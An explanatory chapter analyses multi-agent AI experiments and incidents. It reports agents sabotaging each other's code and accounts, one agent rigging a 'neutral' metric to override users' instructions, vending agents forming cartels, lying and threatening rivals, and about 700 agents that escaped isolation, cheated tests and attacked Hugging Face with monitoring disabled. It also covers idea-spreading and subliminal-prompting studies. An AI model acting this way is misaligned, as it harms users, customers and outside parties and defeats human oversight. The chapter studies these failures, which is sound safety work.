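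Ben could also make the outcome depend on another agent's harmless action. Suppose he sabotages the task only when Ana sends the figures as a table. Replacing her table with a sentence rescues the run, while repeating the original step does not, so the replay correctly shows that Ana's message made the difference. Canale and Soulis note that their score rewards an effective intervention, which need not correct the original cause. An operator who treated the result as proof of guilt would exclude Ana instead of Ben.

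## Conflict between Claude agents in a shared codebase and a simulated market

In a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agents ended up attacking one another because their instructions contradicted each other. Every agent had set out to follow its own instructions, so the failure could not be traced to one agent doing something wrong.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

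Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment, which the company based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own computer, and all three could edit a Python program on a fourth. Each copy was instructed to convert the program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

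Suppose Ana has to convert the program to Rust and Ben has to convert it to TypeScript. Ana installs her version, and Ben soon replaces it with his. No error has occurred in the sense used so far, because Ben meant to install his version and Ana correctly sees that he did, but she has to guess why. Ben may be a saboteur, or someone may have given them both the same program by mistake.

Every model that Anthropic tested was quick to assume that the other agents were impeding it on purpose, when the real cause was a mistake in assigning work. The agents began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's.

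The suspicion was wrong at first but soon became accurate. Once Ana has disabled Ben's account, he is right to think that she is obstructing him deliberately, and his reply confirms her suspicion of him. Two tit-for-tat players also retaliate after an accident, but they can only answer one defection with another, whereas these agents could respond to an overwritten file by locking another agent out of the system. Disguised code could also spread the conflict, since Ben might retaliate against Carla for something Ana did.

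Better error correction would not have solved the problem. The codebase could use only one language, so even agents that understood each other perfectly could not all have carried out their instructions. The situation is closer to the Battle of the Sexes than to the prisoner's dilemma. Ana's best move was probably to stop and ask whoever had given her the task.

### What ended the fighting

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed to stop or resolved the conflict in some other way. Some runs reached none of these outcomes.

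With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

Truces became possible when the agents realised that their instructions conflicted and their colleagues were not hostile. In many of these runs they left apologies in the shared files, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. This behaviour resembles contrite tit for tat, which fails when the players disagree about who did what. The written notes gave the agents a shared account of events, which players lack when they see only each other's moves. However, an agent could write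 the same apology to get its rivals to lower their guard.

The 98 per cent figure covers only how the runs ended, not how much damage the agents did first. Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, and some runs that one agent had won by force became truces only after the winner restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and can take forceful action faster. It suspects that the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. That explanation fits the results, but the models also differ in many other ways.

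In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by comparing how well the program ran in each language. The Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions, although those users had not agreed to let the agents choose the language.

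The truce rate also applies only to agents that share a codebase with copies of themselves. When a Mythos 5 agent proposes a truce to two other Mythos 5 agents, they probably reason as it does. Anthropic found elsewhere that copies behave very much alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. If a Mythos 5 agent shared a codebase with two Opus 4.6 agents, they might lock it out before agreeing to a truce.

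Agents can avoid some of these conflicts by dividing the work. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. They had a shared forum, so they knew about each other from the start. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few became part of the game, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well while also working on each other's files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. Dividing the work would not have helped the three agents with the Python program, because their instructions covered the whole program.

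### Competing vending machines

Anthropic also reports results from Vending-Bench 2, a simulated market created by the company Andon Labs, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model starts with $500, finds suppliers and bargains with them by e-mail, manages stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance.

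Vending-Bench Arena has several models run competing vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to a description quoted in Futurism. The agents can message and trade with one another. The online summary *Andon Labs* quotes instructions under which "only the most profitable agents" may continue after the year ends, while the others face shutdown. An agent that must finish ahead of its rivals gains nothing from a deal that helps them more, although generosity can work in a tournament that adds up points.

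Andon Labs recalls in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. An early version of Mythos Preview, for example, turned a rival into a dependent wholesale customer.

Anthropic traced part of this behaviour to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

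Andon Labs found no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, less often than its predecessors. One agent agreed to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore overstates the change when writing in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that lying, illegal cartels, threats against rivals and unpaid refunds disappeared once the training was gone.

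A threat of this kind keeps players cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For the sellers, a cartel is mutual cooperation at the customers' expense, and undercutting it is defection. In another simulated market, Anthropic gave three to eight competing agents a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public list. Making agents better at cooperating with each other may therefore also make them better at cheating everyone else.

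### Two kinds of training, removed together

This comparison can't show whether the business training or the training against adversarial agents caused the dishonesty, because Anthropic removed both at once and Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Separating the causes would require four versions of an otherwise identical model: one with both kinds of training, one with neither, and one with each kind alone. The dishonesty might appear only when a model has both, if business training makes the model seek profit and adversarial training teaches it to treat other agents as opponents.

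Opus 4.8 may also have behaved better because it expected punishment. Andon Labs reports that the model often knew it was in a simulation and sometimes wondered what penalties the designers had built in. One agent turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons for refusing. An agent that behaves well because it fears a penalty may not do so in a market where it expects none.

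The change also cost money. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 had bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's weaker results to falling for scams and negotiating poorly. The table shows final balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

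| | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 finished $7,945 behind at maximum effort but only $2,184 behind at high effort, so the missing training probably does not explain the whole loss. Andon Labs suggests a problem with memory. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often and may have forgotten more.

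The misconduct returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies, and another that invented a cheaper quote from a rival to pressure a supplier. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that they differ. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

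### Suspicion and judgement

These results suggest a trade-off between resisting exploitation and cooperating. An agent that expects others to cheat will refuse more offers, disclose less and threaten sooner. This protects it from swindlers, but an honest partner may mistake it for hostility. Anderson adds that pressure to resist exploitation might tie an agent more closely to its current goal, making it harder for people to correct. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* speculates that removing the training also weakened the model's resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable to these attacks than Opus 4.7, though additional safeguards closed the gap in practice.

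The right amount of suspicion depends on how common cheats are. Suppose Ana receives offers from suppliers, and an honest deal earns her $30 while a scam costs her $100. The table gives her average gain per offer under three policies.

| Ana's policy | Honest offers refused | Scams refused | Gain if 10% are scams | Gain if 30% are scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0% | 0% | $17.00 | −$9.00 |
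| Suspicious | 40% | 90% | $15.20 | $9.60 |
| Discerning | 10% | 90% | $23.30 | $15.90 |

Suspicion loses Ana a little money in a market where scams are rare and saves her a lot where they are common. She does best in both markets if she gets better at telling scams from honest offers, so the trade-off is unavoidable only if her judgement stays the same.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could catch the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

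The other experiment rewarded trust. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while only one agent knew each fact that favoured the better one. For the group to choose well, an agent had to speak up against the apparent consensus and the others had to believe it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

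Anthropic warns that making agents more or less trusting would solve one of these problems and worsen the other. That is true of changing how trusting they are in general, but Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so better judgement can reduce both problems. A result from the Arena also hints that the trade-off is avoidable. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 there with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but he was citing results from Andon Labs.

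### Agents that followed their peers

Whereas the agents in the shared codebase trusted each other too little, a much larger group of agents trusted each other too much during a security test at OpenAI in July 2026. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

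This conflict also began with a mistake in assigning work, which gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They started looking for ways to cheat the test, and the attack grew out of this joint effort. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing. They realised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Anderson quotes one agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

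A majority vote would not have stopped these agents, because most of them had joined in, and each agent that joined gave the next another reason to join. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader quotes a passage saying that one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

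The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to such peers. Anderson points out that agents probably found the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may mainly have used its messages to justify what they were doing anyway. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker refusals. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI unpaid for six days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

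According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part, and that this may have made them too ready to defer to other agents. If so, training for cooperation made OpenAI's agents too compliant, while training that included resistance to adversaries helped make Anthropic's dishonest. But each company reached its explanation by looking back at one model's training, not by running an experiment that changed only that training.

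### A warning against contagious ideas

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested how easily one agent can spread a harmful idea to others. Six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send messages, while the other five began with ordinary coding tasks. To make the instructions more persuasive, the researchers had a language model rewrite them over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the ideology at the end.

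Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales and began planning a network to listen for them. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread to agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but to none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread poorly when the agent with the idea could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass it on. Agents without a task of their own were more likely to adopt ideas.

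Adding a brief warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, though they expect larger and more capable groups to strain the existing protections more.

Anderson accepts that the risk was easy to reduce in these tests, but suspects that this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate. A researcher would have to start with ideas likely to arise and spread in a real group of agents. Most of the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues chose had nothing to do with the coding project, so a warned agent could easily recognise them as a distraction. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the messages offered stuck agents help with their own tasks, and a warning against strange ideologies might not make an agent refuse a useful tip from a colleague.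 The measure of infection might also miss such cases, because an agent can join an attack without arguing for it in its memory file.

The receiving agent may be unable to notice some influences. *Subliminal prompting* uses seemingly unrelated text to bias a language model towards a concept. *Thought Virus* reports that one agent biased this way passed the bias through a whole network of six agents, in both layouts tested. The effect weakened as it spread but did not disappear. Anderson expects this kind of influence to be much harder to filter or monitor because the messages that carry it look harmless.
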